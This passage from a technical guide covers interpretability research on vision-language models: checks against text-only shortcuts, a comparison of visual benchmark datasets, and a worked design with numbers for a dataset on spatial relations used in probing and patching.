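The baseline is also rather weak, because Naive Bayes ignores almost all word order. A stricter control would give the same replies to a text-only language model and train the same kind of probe on that model's vectors. If that probe did equally well, the signal would be in the text of the replies.

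Another type of probe reached 97.4% accuracy for Ovis on radiology questions. It used the difference between the model's vectors with and without the image. But the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, so some of this accuracy probably results from how the labels were defined.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. As evidence, they measured how much a question Q raises the probability of the right answer a*, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

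PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on radiology questions. The radiology questions did not help the model find the right answer, yet it still produced mirages, which Ben-Levi and colleagues attribute to false images. A simpler explanation is that the text suggested a wrong answer. If a question made pneumonia seem likely and the scan showed healthy lungs, PHI would be negative even if the model had formed no internal image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require interventions such as patching.

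### Four checks before generalising a result

| Check | What to do | What a problem would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Second image source | Repeat the analysis on photographs if the main data are drawings, or the reverse | The route changes, or the circuit stops working |
| Second prompt format | Use an open prompt and one that lists the answers | The information appears at different tokens |
| Two kinds of intervention | Patch between image pairs, then block the same route | The patch changes the answer but the block does no harm, which suggests a fallback or an untested route |
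| Image absent or swapped | Run the same analysis with no image and with the wrong one | The result stays the same |

It is best to change one thing at a time. With two image sources and two prompt formats, running all four combinations shows which change matters. In Salazar and colleagues' experiments, changing the prompt altered the route for recognition, and changing the images altered the route for localisation, so testing only one of these changes would have missed an effect. The extra runs are practical for small models. Each of their experiments took a few hours, and the whole study took the equivalent of a few days on a single high-end graphics card.

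The last check needs adapting to the method. Patching between two runs without images can't change anything, because the runs are identical. The check works better for probes, the logit lens and circuit searches. In the earlier fire engine example, the experimenter could replace every photograph with a grey rectangle and measure the circuit's faithfulness again. If faithfulness stayed at 90%, the circuit wouldn't be evidence of colour vision.

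Swapping the image tests whether the result follows the new picture. A probe that outputs "red" for a picture of a red cube should output "blue" when the cube is replaced with a blue one. The replacement image should resemble the original, since replacing a chest X-ray with a picture of a beach would make the test too easy. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained models not to answer when the image doesn't support an answer, and found that the remaining failures were concentrated where valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart.

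If a result fails one of these checks, the experimenter can still publish it with a narrower claim. The patching results provide good support for the claim that Qwen3-VL-4B locates a single shape on a plain background without using the question's tokens, but the same claim about objects in photographs would be wrong.

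## Choosing among existing datasets

Researchers running these checks may not need to build a dataset, because several existing ones include questions that can't be answered without the image. These datasets come from four kinds of project.

The oldest kind uses rendered scenes. CLEVR (2016) has questions about arrangements of simple solids. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, which has drawings of lines, circles and grids. A second kind uses photographs chosen to make the answers hard to guess. Examples are VSR (2022), What's Up (2023), and MMVP, BLINK, CV-Bench and NaturalBench (all 2024). Interpretability researchers made a third kind for their own experiments. These datasets include Salazar and colleagues' coloured shapes and FUGU, a set of scatter plots that Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) built for *Diagnosing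 Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*.

The fourth kind consists of benchmarks from 2026 that are hard even for the best models. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of visual puzzles that young children can solve. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) was made by filtering 18 older benchmarks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) consists of new questions about what a scene implies but doesn't show.

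| Dataset | Size | Images | Blind score | Image pairs | Known scene contents | Answers | Accuracy of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 100,000 images, about a million questions | Rendered solids | 47% (2016) | Can be rendered | Everything | Word or number | Over 95% for specialised networks (2017) |
| BlindTest | About 4,900 images | Drawings | – | Can be drawn | Everything | Number, letter or yes/no | 40–62% at 7–8B, 97% at 27B (2026) |
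| What's Up | 820 images | Staged photographs | 25% by design | Yes, in sets of four | Two objects and their relation | Choice of caption | 56% (2023) |
| VSR | Over 10,000 captions | Photographs | About 50% by design | Loosely matched | Object names | True/false | About 70% (2022) |
| MMVP | 150 pairs | Photographs | 0% by pairs | Yes, loosely matched | Little | Two options | 25% by pairs (2024) |
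| BLINK | 3,807 questions | Mostly photographs | 15–45% on four tasks (2025) | No | Marked points in some tasks | Multiple choice | 15–54% on four tasks (2025) |
| CV-Bench | 2,638 questions | Photographs | 59–62% on depth (2025) | No | Object positions, some depths | Multiple choice | 62–66% on depth (2025) |
| NaturalBench | 10,000 question-image combinations | Photographs | 0% by groups | Yes, loosely matched | Little | Two options | – |
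| Salazar and colleagues' shapes | 400 images per task | Drawings | 24–25% (2026) | Yes | Everything | One word | 100% at 4B (2026) |
| FUGU | 3,968 questions, 768 plots | Generated plots | – | Yes | Everything | Number or object | 55–69% (2025) |
| BabyVision | 388 questions | Puzzles from the web | – | No | Little | Short answer or multiple choice | 12–15% for small models (2026) |
| MMGist | 7,262 questions | Mixed | – | No | Varies | Short answer or multiple choice | 25–47% below 10B (2026) |
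| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 questions | Photographs and videos | 6.6% (2026) | No | Little | Free text | – |

Scores from 2024 and earlier don't reflect the performance of current models, which are much stronger. Scores from different rows aren't directly comparable, because the chance levels and the models differ.

### Rendered scenes

Each CLEVR picture contains three to ten objects, which vary in shape, size, material and colour. A program placed the objects, rendered the scene and recorded every position. A program also built each question as a chain of simple steps. For "What material is the cube left of the red sphere?", the steps are to find the red sphere, look to its left, pick out the cube and report its material.

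On CLEVR, a network that read only the questions scored about 47% in 2016. That is only about five points more than the 42% scored by giving the most common answer to each type of question, which works fairly well because many answers are "yes", "no" or a small number. A bigger concern today is that a model may have trained on the same question templates, since The Cauldron, a public collection of training data for VLMs, includes CLEVR.

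The best reason to use CLEVR now is its public generator. A researcher can render a scene, change the colour of one object and render it again, which gives an image pair with no editing flaws. These pairs suit patching experiments on colour, material or spatial relations. Simple questions work best, because it's hard to tell which step of a four-step question a patch has affected.

BlindTest consists of seven tasks, such as counting the points where two lines cross, judging whether two circles overlap, and naming the circled letter in a word. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues varied the size of the pictures and usually the line width, and asked each question in two wordings. Four leading models averaged 58.07% in 2024, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%.

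Newer open models' scores on VLMsAreBlind vary widely. Qwen reports 96.9% for its 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a table of results from April 2026, lists 61.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 40.3% for the older Qwen2.5-VL. Different prompts or scoring may explain part of the gap.

The simple drawings still allow shortcuts. In the two-circle task, the circles appear at 16 distances. They overlap at five, touch at one and are separate at ten, so a model that always answers "no" is right at least 62.5% of the time, although the published chance level is 50%. GPT-4o scored 75.9% on this task, only about 13 percentage points better than always answering "no".

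Models can also take shortcuts that use the picture. All four models from 2024 were at least 83% accurate at counting five overlapping circles, but all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped to near zero with six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute this to the Olympic logo. Gemini's score on the whole task was 20.25%, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "5". A circuit found on the five-circle pictures might therefore recognise a logo rather than count. A blind test can't detect this, because the model needs the image to recognise the logo.

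BlindTest suits experiments that locate a failure and experiments that study success at a chosen level of difficulty. For the first, linear probes on the image encoders of two small open VLMs solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had the information even though the models often answered wrongly. For the second, when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the overlapping circles apart, both Claude models in the test counted the circles correctly in at least 96% of the pictures, and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision did so in 72%. An experimenter can widen the spacing until a model succeeds, then narrow it to see which part of the mechanism fails first.

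### Photographs chosen to need sight

The six photographic datasets differ mainly in how closely their images match.

**What's Up** has the most closely matched images. Each set contains four photographs of the same two household objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. For each photograph, the model picks one of four captions that differ only in the preposition. Each caption is right for one photograph in the set, so a model that always picks the same caption scores exactly 25%.

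This makes What's Up a good choice for patching spatial relations in real photographs. Its main weakness is that a table or chair takes up much of the frame, so a model may be able to answer from the mug's position in the picture without relating it to the table. Salazar and colleagues' drawings have a similar weakness, because one shape was always in the centre. The What's Up photographs of two small objects side by side are probably safer. The dataset is also small, and keeping only the examples that the model answers correctly will shrink it further.

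**VSR** covers far more relations (66). Annotators saw two photographs containing the same kinds of object and wrote a caption, such as "The cat is behind the laptop", that was true of one and false of the other. The caption alone therefore gives no clue to whether it is true, as long as both photographs pass later checks and the researcher keeps them together when sampling the data.

The photographs in a VSR pair can differ in almost everything besides the relation, so patching between them would also copy information about the room, the lighting and the breed of cat. Some captions are also ambiguous, because "left of the man" can mean the viewer's left or the man's. VSR is more useful for testing whether a finding about one relation, such as "left of", extends to others, such as "behind" or "facing".

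**MMVP** consists of pairs of photographs to which CLIP gives nearly identical vectors but DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, gives clearly different ones. Each pair has a question about the visible difference, such as which way a dog is facing. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both photographs, so random guessing scores 25%.

The dataset has only 150 pairs of photographs, spread over nine kinds of visual difference, such as orientation and viewpoint, so there are few examples of each. In 2024, LLaVA 1.5 scored about 25% and people about 96%. LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP, and its vectors for the two photographs in a pair may contain too little of the difference between them for a patch to transfer. The pairs are better suited to comparing VLMs that have different encoders.

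**NaturalBench** blocks more shortcuts than the other photographic sets. Each group combines two photographs with two questions, and swapping only the photograph or only the question changes the answer. A model that ignores either the photographs or the questions therefore can't get all four answers right. Random guessing gets all four right in one group out of 16.

NaturalBench starts from photographs that models like CLIP had matched with the wrong captions, so its groups of photographs and questions aren't a representative sample of ordinary pictures. In 2024, GPT-4o got about 40% of the groups right, and people got over 90%. The photographs in a group also differ in many ways at once. NaturalBench is therefore most useful before an experiment, to test whether a model combines the image with the question.

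**BLINK** turns 14 established computer-vision tasks into multiple-choice questions. In the correspondence tasks that Fu and colleagues used, the first picture has one marked point, the second has four, and the model chooses which of the four matches the first picture's point. In the art task, the model picks which of two paintings has the same style as a third. People average 95.7% accuracy across all of BLINK.

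In Fu and colleagues' tests, four VLMs gained almost nothing from the images on the correspondence tasks. On art style, three of them gained 8 to 10 points and the fourth gained none. Researchers should therefore treat BLINK as separate tasks and run a blind test on each. The correspondence tasks are suitable for comparing what an encoder represents with what the full model answers. They are suitable for circuit searches only with newer models, and only if random crops prevent the markers' positions from revealing the answer.

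**CV-Bench** is more convenient for probing. Its questions about counts, positions, depth and distance were generated from the labels of existing photo collections, then checked by people. In a depth question, two objects are marked with boxes, and the model must pick the one closer to the camera. Because the researcher knows where both objects are, they also know which image tokens to examine.

The answers to CV-Bench's depth questions can often be guessed from the objects' names, and the VLMs that Fu and colleagues tested scored at most 5.6 points higher with the image than without it. Before training a probe on these questions, a researcher should balance the answers for each kind of object. A researcher could instead train the probe on other photographs, as Fu and colleagues did, and use CV-Bench only to test it.

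### A chart-reading set made to locate failures

Tartaglini and colleagues designed FUGU to trace where in a model an error arises, whereas most datasets only show that the model answered wrongly. Its scatter plots contain 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points at whole-number positions. Each point has a unique combination of shape and colour, so a question can refer unambiguously to "the red square". The model has to count the points, give a point's coordinates, calculate the distance between two points, find the highest or lowest, or calculate the mean position.

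Three open models scored between 55% and 69.3%. In counting, all three fell from 100% with one point to 0% with sixteen. Tartaglini and colleagues then looked for the cause in four stages:

1. **Patch the image encoder.** They patched the vectors for the parts of the picture that contained points. At the first layer this always changed the answer to that of the other plot, as it must, because it amounts to swapping the pictures. In later layers it worked less often, since the information had spread to other patches.
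2. **Ask for the coordinates.** On the plots with many points, LLaMA 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision listed only about 20% of the coordinates correctly. InternVL3 made few mistakes.
3. **Supply the coordinates.** When the prompt gave the correct coordinates, LLaMA 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially on most tasks. Making them start from their own lists helped little or did harm.
4. **Probe each layer.** Linear probes recovered the points' positions from all three encoders with 100% accuracy, including combinations of coordinates that were absent from the probes' training data. Inside the language models the probes did worse, with a sharp drop in LLaVA-OneVision.

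Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the hand-off from the encoder to the language model. The evidence fits that conclusion well for LLaVA-OneVision but is less decisive for LLaMA 3.2, in which the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. A linear probe can also miss information that a language model encodes nonlinearly. The models still made errors when they had the correct coordinates, so misreading the plot wasn't the only source of error.

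The explanation also doesn't cover every chart task. In a second set of plots, with 16 to 128 points, the models judged correlations, clusters, curves and outliers. Giving the models the correct coordinates made them worse at all four tasks. Finetuning on 100,000 examples of both sets raised accuracy by 18.5 to 23.5 percentage points, but the best model reached only 85.9%.

FUGU needs its own blind test, because its design makes some answers easy to guess. A third of the plots contain a single point, so always answering "one" gets a third of the counting questions right. Questions about means are even easier to guess. Positions run from 1 to 8, so the average of 16 random points is close to 4.5, and the scoring accepts a mean rounded up or down. Always answering "4" would be right for roughly four fifths of the 16-point plots on either axis. Questions about the position of a named point are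 much harder to guess and are the best part of FUGU for patching and probing.

Other datasets made for interpretability suit narrower questions. Salazar and colleagues' shapes are useful for studying how a model gets from the picture to the answer, and Nikankin and colleagues' five matched tasks are useful for comparing picture and text circuits. SVO-Probes contains photographs whose labels differ in one word. Visual CounterFact is useful for studying how a model handles conflicts between the picture and what it learned in training.

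### The hard benchmarks of 2026

**BabyVision** shows how far models are from human perception. Chen and colleagues chose about 100 example puzzles based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar pictures. They discarded pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each remaining picture, and two experts had to agree on the answer. The 22 types of puzzle include following a tangled line, matching a shadow and counting stacked blocks.

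Adults scored 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 49.7% in January 2026. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models scored 14.6% and 13.1%. About a third of the questions are multiple choice. If these have four options each, a model that guessed on them and got every other question wrong would score about 9%, so the small models' scores show very little skill. Qwen has since reported 34.8% and 44.6% for its Qwen3.5-27B in two settings.

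Chen and colleagues argue that models fail because they turn shapes into words and lose detail. Their evidence is mostly Gemini's written reasoning, which may not reflect what happens inside the model, although the experiments with squiggles support the same explanation. An interpretability researcher could use BabyVision as a source of ideas. For example, it is easy to redraw a line-tracing puzzle with fewer crossings and make a matching partner image.

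**MMGist** began with an audit in which Yuan and colleagues gave five inexpensive models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, without the images. Each model answered every question eight times. Average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. They removed a question if its average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions, which eliminated 9,465 questions (40.7%).

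They then removed 4,954 questions that 12 VLMs nearly always answered correctly with the image, and 1,569 with wrong answers, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring. The remaining 7,262 questions include only 15.7% of the questions from MMMU but 96% of those from ZeroBench, a small set that is very hard for all models.

Like the filters behind MMStar, MMMU-Pro and VSI-Bench-Debiased, this filter can miss some questions whose text helps models guess the answer. For example, it would keep a four-option question that the models answered correctly 45% of the time without the image.

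The filtering hardly changed how 27 models ranked, with a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings before and after, where 1 means identical order. Questions that need no image may therefore not badly mislead someone who only wants to know which model is best. They are a bigger problem for an interpretability researcher, whose result depends on how a model answers particular questions. MMGist's text-only audit is useful for choosing which older benchmarks to avoid, but the benchmark itself mixes too many subjects to be suitable for finding one circuit.

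**Humanity's Sixth Sense** tests a different ability. Its questions might ask whether a van would fit between two parked cars, or why someone stopped running after a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and 522 passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected a question if enlarging part of the picture made the answer obvious. People scored 93.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%.

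Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra without the pictures and videos. It scored 6.6% over three attempts at each question. It passed only 4 of the 522 questions on all three attempts, but 67 at least once. Guo and colleagues attribute most of these passes to guessing on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it.

The numbers support this. If the model tossed a coin on 77 questions and failed the rest, it would pass about 67 at least once and about 10 every time. There is no sign of a large group of questions whose text reliably gives the answer. A few questions do give away the answer, though. One mentions rescue workers clearing a muddy channel and asks what caused it, and the model correctly guessed a flash flood.

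The blind score may still be too low, because the prompt told the model not to guess and to admit when it lacked information. Asadi and colleagues' comparison of prompts showed that such instructions can hide what a model can infer. The test is worth repeating with the ordinary prompt. The blind score was higher for videos (11.7%) than for still images (2.4%), so the still images are the safer choice for a study of vision.

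These questions are unsuitable for patching despite their low blind score, because the answers are free text and no single token contains the answer. Another model grades each answer against a list of required points. Many questions also combine perception with knowledge of people and physics. They are better for testing whether a model that handles simple pictures well can also interpret a real scene.

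### The trade-off between difficulty and usability

Benchmark builders look for questions that models get wrong, because a benchmark that every model passes can't rank them. Most circuit researchers instead need questions that the model gets right, because they usually keep only the image pairs where it answers correctly for both images.

This requirement quickly uses up a hard dataset. Suppose someone makes 1,000 image pairs, and a model's errors on the two images are independent. If its accuracy on single images is a, it gets both right in about 1,000a² pairs:

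| Accuracy on single images | Example of a model and dataset at this level | Usable pairs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Qwen3-VL-4B on Salazar and colleagues' shapes | 1,000 |
| 96.9% | Qwen3.5-27B on BlindTest | 939 |
| 61.9% | Qwen3-VL-8B on BlindTest | 383 |
| 46.8% | Qwen3.5-9B on MMGist | 219 |
| 14.6% | Qwen3-VL-4B on BabyVision | 21 |

Fewer pairs would be usable than the last rows show, because some of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. BabyVision actually has 388 questions, and Qwen3-VL-4B gets about 57 right, which is fewer than three per puzzle type on average.

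Difficulty is also a poor sign that a question needs vision. Salazar and colleagues' questions about shapes are trivially easy with the picture, yet Qwen3-VL-4B does no better than chance without it. Many MMMU questions are hard for most people but don't require the picture. A researcher should select for a wide vision gap and high accuracy with the image, regardless of how impressive the task sounds.

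This makes the questions that MMGist left out more interesting than those it kept. The 4,954 questions removed in its second round had already passed the text-only filter, and 12 VLMs answered them correctly more than 90% of the time on average when given the image. Yuan and colleagues discarded them because they no longer separate strong models from weak ones, but a circuit search needs questions much like these. CountBench, a set of photographs for counting objects, lost 74.1% of its remaining questions at this stage. The discarded questions would still need partner images, a stricter blind test and a check that the small model under study can answer them too.

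Capability benchmarks can also become usable as models improve. In 2024 no model was reliable on BlindTest, but now an open model with 27 billion parameters nearly solves it. Before using it for a circuit search, a researcher should draw new pictures from the same rules, since the originals have been public long enough to appear in training data. Patching a 27-billion-parameter model also takes more computing power than patching a 4-billion-parameter one. If it takes too much, the researcher can make the drawings easier and use the smaller model, but the resulting circuit may then explain only the easy cases.

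A hard dataset is the right choice for studying why a model fails. FUGU's questions about many points were useful because the models got them wrong even though the answer was still present in their encoders. The experimenter also needs some easy cases from the same task, to compare the working mechanism with the broken one. For example, InternVL3 could reliably locate points on plots with fewer than 16 points.

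## A complete design worked through with numbers

An invented dataset shows how these choices fit together. The research question is how a small open VLM, such as Qwen3-VL-4B, represents whether one shape is left of, right of, above or below another. Numbers without a cited source are calculated, not measured.

The research question is how information gets from the picture to the answer, so it's enough that a model can't solve the task from the answer options alone. Because a short sentence can state the relation, the dataset can't support claims about visual information that can't be put into words.

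### Building the grid

Each drawing shows two different shapes in two different colours. The question asks where one of them (the target) is in relation to the other (the reference). Six shapes give 6 × 5 = 30 choices of target and reference, and six colours give 30 ways to colour them. With four relations, that makes

30 × 30 × 4 = 3,600 scenes

A scene here is a picture with a question. A red circle left of a blue square is the same arrangement as a blue square right of a red circle, so the 3,600 scenes need only 1,800 different arrangements. The builder should draw only one of the two versions. Otherwise, the same picture could appear in both the probe's training set and its test set.

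The shapes also need positions. With the reference always in the centre, as in Salazar and colleagues' drawings, the target's cell would give away the answer. Putting the two shapes in any neighbouring cells of a larger grid weakens this cue but can't remove it, because a shape in the leftmost column is never to the right of anything. On a grid of N × N cells with all placements equally common, the best guess from the target's cell alone is right in this share of scenes:

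N² / 4N(N − 1) = N / 4(N − 1)

This gives 37.5% for a 3 × 3 grid and 30% for a 6 × 6 grid. The 6 × 6 grid is better because its figure is closer to chance, which is 25%. Its cells can also line up with the model's image tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used pictures that Qwen3-VL-8B turns into 12 × 12 image tokens of 32 × 32 pixels each. In a picture of that size, each cell of a 6 × 6 grid covers exactly four tokens, so no token includes parts of two cells.

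### Drawing a balanced sample

The goal is a sample of 400 scenes, 100 per relation. Drawing 100 at random for each relation would leave accidental patterns. For example, the red circle would be the target in about 11 of the 400 scenes, and the answer might be "left" in six of them.

It is safer to draw 100 combinations of shapes and colours and use each one in all four relations. These four scenes form a family:

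| Target's cell | Reference's cell | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, column 2 | Row 3, column 3 | Where is the red circle in relation to the blue square? | Left |
| Row 3, column 3 | Row 3, column 2 | The same | Right |
| Row 4, column 5 | Row 5, column 5 | The same | Above |
| Row 5, column 5 | Row 4, column 5 | The same | Below |

Every shape, colour and wording now appears equally often with each answer, so none of them predicts it. The shapes don't have to be equally common, so the 100 families don't need to divide evenly among the 30 ordered shape pairs. Twenty of the pairs can appear in three families each and the other ten in four. The same applies to the colours.

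The builder uses the question in the table for half of the families and "In relation to the blue square, where is the red circle?" for the other half. All four scenes in a family get the same wording.

### Making the partners

Each picture is paired with the one in which the two shapes have swapped places. Both pictures use the same cells and contain the same shapes and colours, so a model can't infer the answer from brightness or total area. The 400 scenes form 200 pairs, half horizontal and half vertical. The pairs also meet the usual conditions for patching.

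It is best to patch all the image tokens first. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues patched only the tokens showing coloured squares, the answer didn't reliably change, but it did when they also patched the surrounding strip of background. The encoder had spread each object's positional information across the tokens in its row or column. Someone who patched only the shapes could wrongly conclude that the image tokens don't carry the relation.

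Four possible answers make the results easier to interpret. If a patch changes "left" to "right", the model has given the partner's answer. If it changes "left" to "above", the patch has probably just disrupted the model. With only two options, both cases could produce "right". Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* when they mirrored the position information in a VLM's image encoder without changing the pixels. In three models, this gave the same answer as flipping the photograph on 84% to 93% of two-option questions, but shifting the positions by half the grid also flipped most answers.

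Probes also need a precaution, because they can learn where objects sit in the picture instead of how they relate to each other. Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained probes to tell which of three squares was first, second or third, using a row towards the left of the picture. In Gemma 3 4B, the probes were perfect on that layout but scored at most 10% when the row sat further right, because they had learned the squares' positions in the picture rather than their order. Probes trained on both layouts did well on both, so the model's activations did contain the order. For the 6 × 6 grid, the experimenter could train on all placements and then test separately on scenes with the target in one of the 16 inner cells. All four relations are equally common for each of those cells, so a probe can't predict the relation from the target's cell alone.

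### How many pairs survive

Suppose the model answers 85% of the scenes correctly and its errors are independent. The expected share of pairs with both answers right is

0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225

That leaves about 144 of the 200 pairs, or 288 of the 400 scenes. Assuming independence matters little at this level of accuracy. The share of pairs that remain would range from 70%, if errors never fell in the same pair, to 85%, if they always did.

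In *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026), LLaVA 1.5 answered 85.35% of the questions about What's Up photographs correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get both questions right in 72.85% of pairs. It got both right in 72.57% of the pairs in which the objects swap places. But the independence assumption fails badly for models that ignore the scene. Two language models given the paper's scenes as text nearly always answered "left" or "above". They scored 50% on single questions, which would predict 25% of pairs, but got no pairs right.

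The filter can also upset the balance by favouring one axis, though "left" and "right" stay equally common because it keeps or drops both together. The first three rows below assume an average accuracy of 85%. The last uses the accuracies that Cui, Prakash and colleagues measured for Pixtral-12B on a related task with coloured shapes.

| Accuracy on left, right, above, below | Horizontal pairs kept, of 100 | Vertical pairs kept, of 100 | Vertical share |
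|---|---|---|---|
| 85, 85, 85, 85 | 72 | 72 | 50% |
| 95, 95, 75, 75 | 90 | 56 | 38% |
| 95, 95, 100, 50 | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 25, 57, 68, 69 (Pixtral) | 14 | 47 | 77% |

Reporting each axis separately avoids most of the problem. If an analysis needs the full balance of shapes and colours across all four relations, it can use only families with four right answers. At 85% accuracy, that leaves about 52 of the 100 families (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

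To end up with 200 usable pairs after these losses, at a survival rate of 72%, the experimenter needs to start with about 277, so 140 families would be enough. Smaller samples can also work. Cui, Prakash and colleagues repeated their patching experiments with 100 pairs per condition instead of 50, and the largest effect in each condition typically changed by only 0.01 on a probability scale. Estimates of weak effects changed more, by up to 0.23.

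If a pilot shows much lower accuracy, the prompt may be the cause. LLaVA 1.5 scored 28.5% on Salazar and colleagues' drawings, where the question was open. It scored 92.6% on Song and colleagues' drawings, where the question named two options, such as left and right. The drawings also differed, and chance was 50% on the two-option question. A builder who lists the options should ask each question with the options in both orders, and count it as correct only if both answers are right.

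### Rules to set before running the tests

Writing down the thresholds first prevents the builder from choosing them to fit the results. These are suitable for the example:

| Test | Pass | If the dataset fails |
|---|---|---|
| No picture, before and after training a text-only model on other families | Exactly 100 of 400 right, and no pair with both right | Look for text that differs within a family, or a picture that still reaches the model |
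| A sentence stating the relation, in place of the picture | At least 90% right | Reword the question |
| Partner's picture swapped in | Both answers right in at least 60 of 100 pairs on each axis | Simplify the drawings or drop the axis |

**The blind test** should give a score of exactly 25%. The four scenes in a family share one text and have four different answers. A model that picks the most probable of the four permitted words, without random sampling, always gives the same answer to the same text, so it gets one of the four right. The usual margin of about four points around chance doesn't apply, and any other score is a sign of a fault in the files or the code.

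**The caption test** is usually used to find questions that a description can't answer. Here the description should be enough, because the relation is easy to put into words. A low score would suggest that the model misunderstands the question, for example by giving the reference's position instead of the target's. The test should use the VLM under study, and the description should name the target first in half of the families.

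The swapped-image test needs a separate threshold for each axis because a model may use the picture for only one of them. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, found such a case in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they replaced the picture with a grey one, accuracy fell from 82% to 49% on questions about left and right, but barely changed on questions about above and below (59% with the original picture, 60% with the grey one). The model was right on nearly all the "above" questions and about 40% of the "below" ones, so it mostly defaulted to "above". A linear probe still decoded the vertical answer with 94% accuracy, better than the horizontal one. The probe had apparently picked up the default, so an experimenter who relied on it would have studied the wrong axis.

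A score below chance is also informative. For front and behind, the same model scored 31% with the picture and 45% without it. The model was using the picture, but in a way that led to wrong answers. An experimenter could study this as an error, but not as a working mechanism.

### A failure and its repair

Suppose the program that writes the questions names the shapes from left to right and top to bottom. If the red circle is on the left, the question is "Where is the red circle in relation to the blue square?" If it is on the right, the question is "In relation to the blue square, where is the red circle?" Both questions sound natural, so someone reading through the dataset might not notice the pattern.

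The order of naming now reveals one of the answer's two bits. When the target comes first, the answer is "left" or "above", and when the reference comes first, it is "right" or "below". Only the remaining bit has to come from the picture.

A blind test on an untrained model could miss this fault, because a model that always answers "left" scores exactly 25% and gets no pairs right. A text-only model trained on other families could learn to answer "left" to one wording and "right" to the other. It would score 50%, getting every horizontal pair right and no vertical ones, so the blind test after training would reveal the fault. Comparing the questions within each pair as text would reveal it sooner and with almost no effort.

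The fault would have damaged the experiments too. A probe on the question's tokens could have distinguished left from right without any visual information. The two questions in a pair would also not have lined up token by token, so patching activations at the text tokens would have copied information about the wording along with any information from the picture.

To fix this, the program should choose each family's wording before it chooses any positions. The builder then has to regenerate the questions and repeat all three tests, including those that passed, because the new wording may affect how well the model understands the task. Both wordings are worth keeping, because Song and colleagues averaged over two such wordings when they looked for an internal direction that marks which shape is the target, so that they wouldn't mistake the first-named shape for the target.

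### Adding photographs

What's Up is a good natural-image counterpart for left and right. One of its two parts has 408 photographs, each showing two small objects. In half of them, one object is in front of or behind the other. In the remaining 204, one object is to the left or right of the other, and these photographs form 102 pairs in which the same two objects swap positions.

Above and below are harder to match. The other part of What's Up has objects on and under furniture, but "on" also means that the furniture supports the object. Cui, Yang and colleagues found signs that models treat this relation differently from left and right, although under a stricter count the difference was clear only in InternVL3-2B. Turning photographs upside down would produce very odd pictures. COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs, includes above and below, and *Readout Blindness* (2026) lists a version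 with 404 questions balanced by direction. But Song and colleagues point out that their subset of COCO-spatial has no partner pictures with the objects' positions swapped. It can be used to test accuracy and probes, but it isn't ready for patching.

The experimenter should decide beforehand how to interpret a disagreement between drawings and photographs:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next experiment |
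|---|---|---|
| The circuit from the drawings fails on photographs for both axes | Photographs need an extra step, such as finding the objects among others | Put the drawn shapes on photographic backgrounds |
| Only the vertical results disagree | "On" differs from "above", or the model uses height as a sign of distance | Separate the photographs by relation and by distance |
| The model answers few of the photograph pairs correctly | There is no working mechanism to compare | Use simpler photographs or a stronger model |

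The second explanation in the middle row comes from perspective. As *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) explains, objects farther away on the same ground appear higher in a picture, and a model may treat "above" and "far" as nearly the same thing. Flat shapes on a white background have no distance, so the drawings can't show whether a model does this. Photographs in which the higher object is the nearer one would help separate the two.

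The photographic backgrounds are a useful middle step because they change the surroundings but not the shapes. If the circuit works on these images but fails on What's Up, the background isn't the cause, and the objects are the next thing to check. Until the cause is clear, the claim should cover only drawings.

### What to publish

A good release lets someone else rebuild the dataset, repeat the tests and disagree with the builder's choices. It should contain:

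- **The generator:** the code, its random seeds and the versions of the drawing software.
- **A record for each scene:** its family, shapes, colours, cells, wording, answer and partner.
- **The test results for each scene:** every model's raw reply with and without the picture, and whether the scene survived the filter.
- **The models and prompts:** the exact model versions, full prompts, picture size, numerical precision and decoding settings.
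- **The rules:** the thresholds with the date on which the builder fixed them, and any failures and repairs.

Raw replies matter because scoring choices can change a result. In Brown and colleagues' audit of CV-Bench, the blind model gained 13.1 points from training when unreadable answers were given the credit of a random guess, and 18.4 points when they were counted as wrong. Anyone calculating margins of error also needs to know which items belong to each family so they can resample whole families, as Song and colleagues did with groups of linked What's Up scenes.

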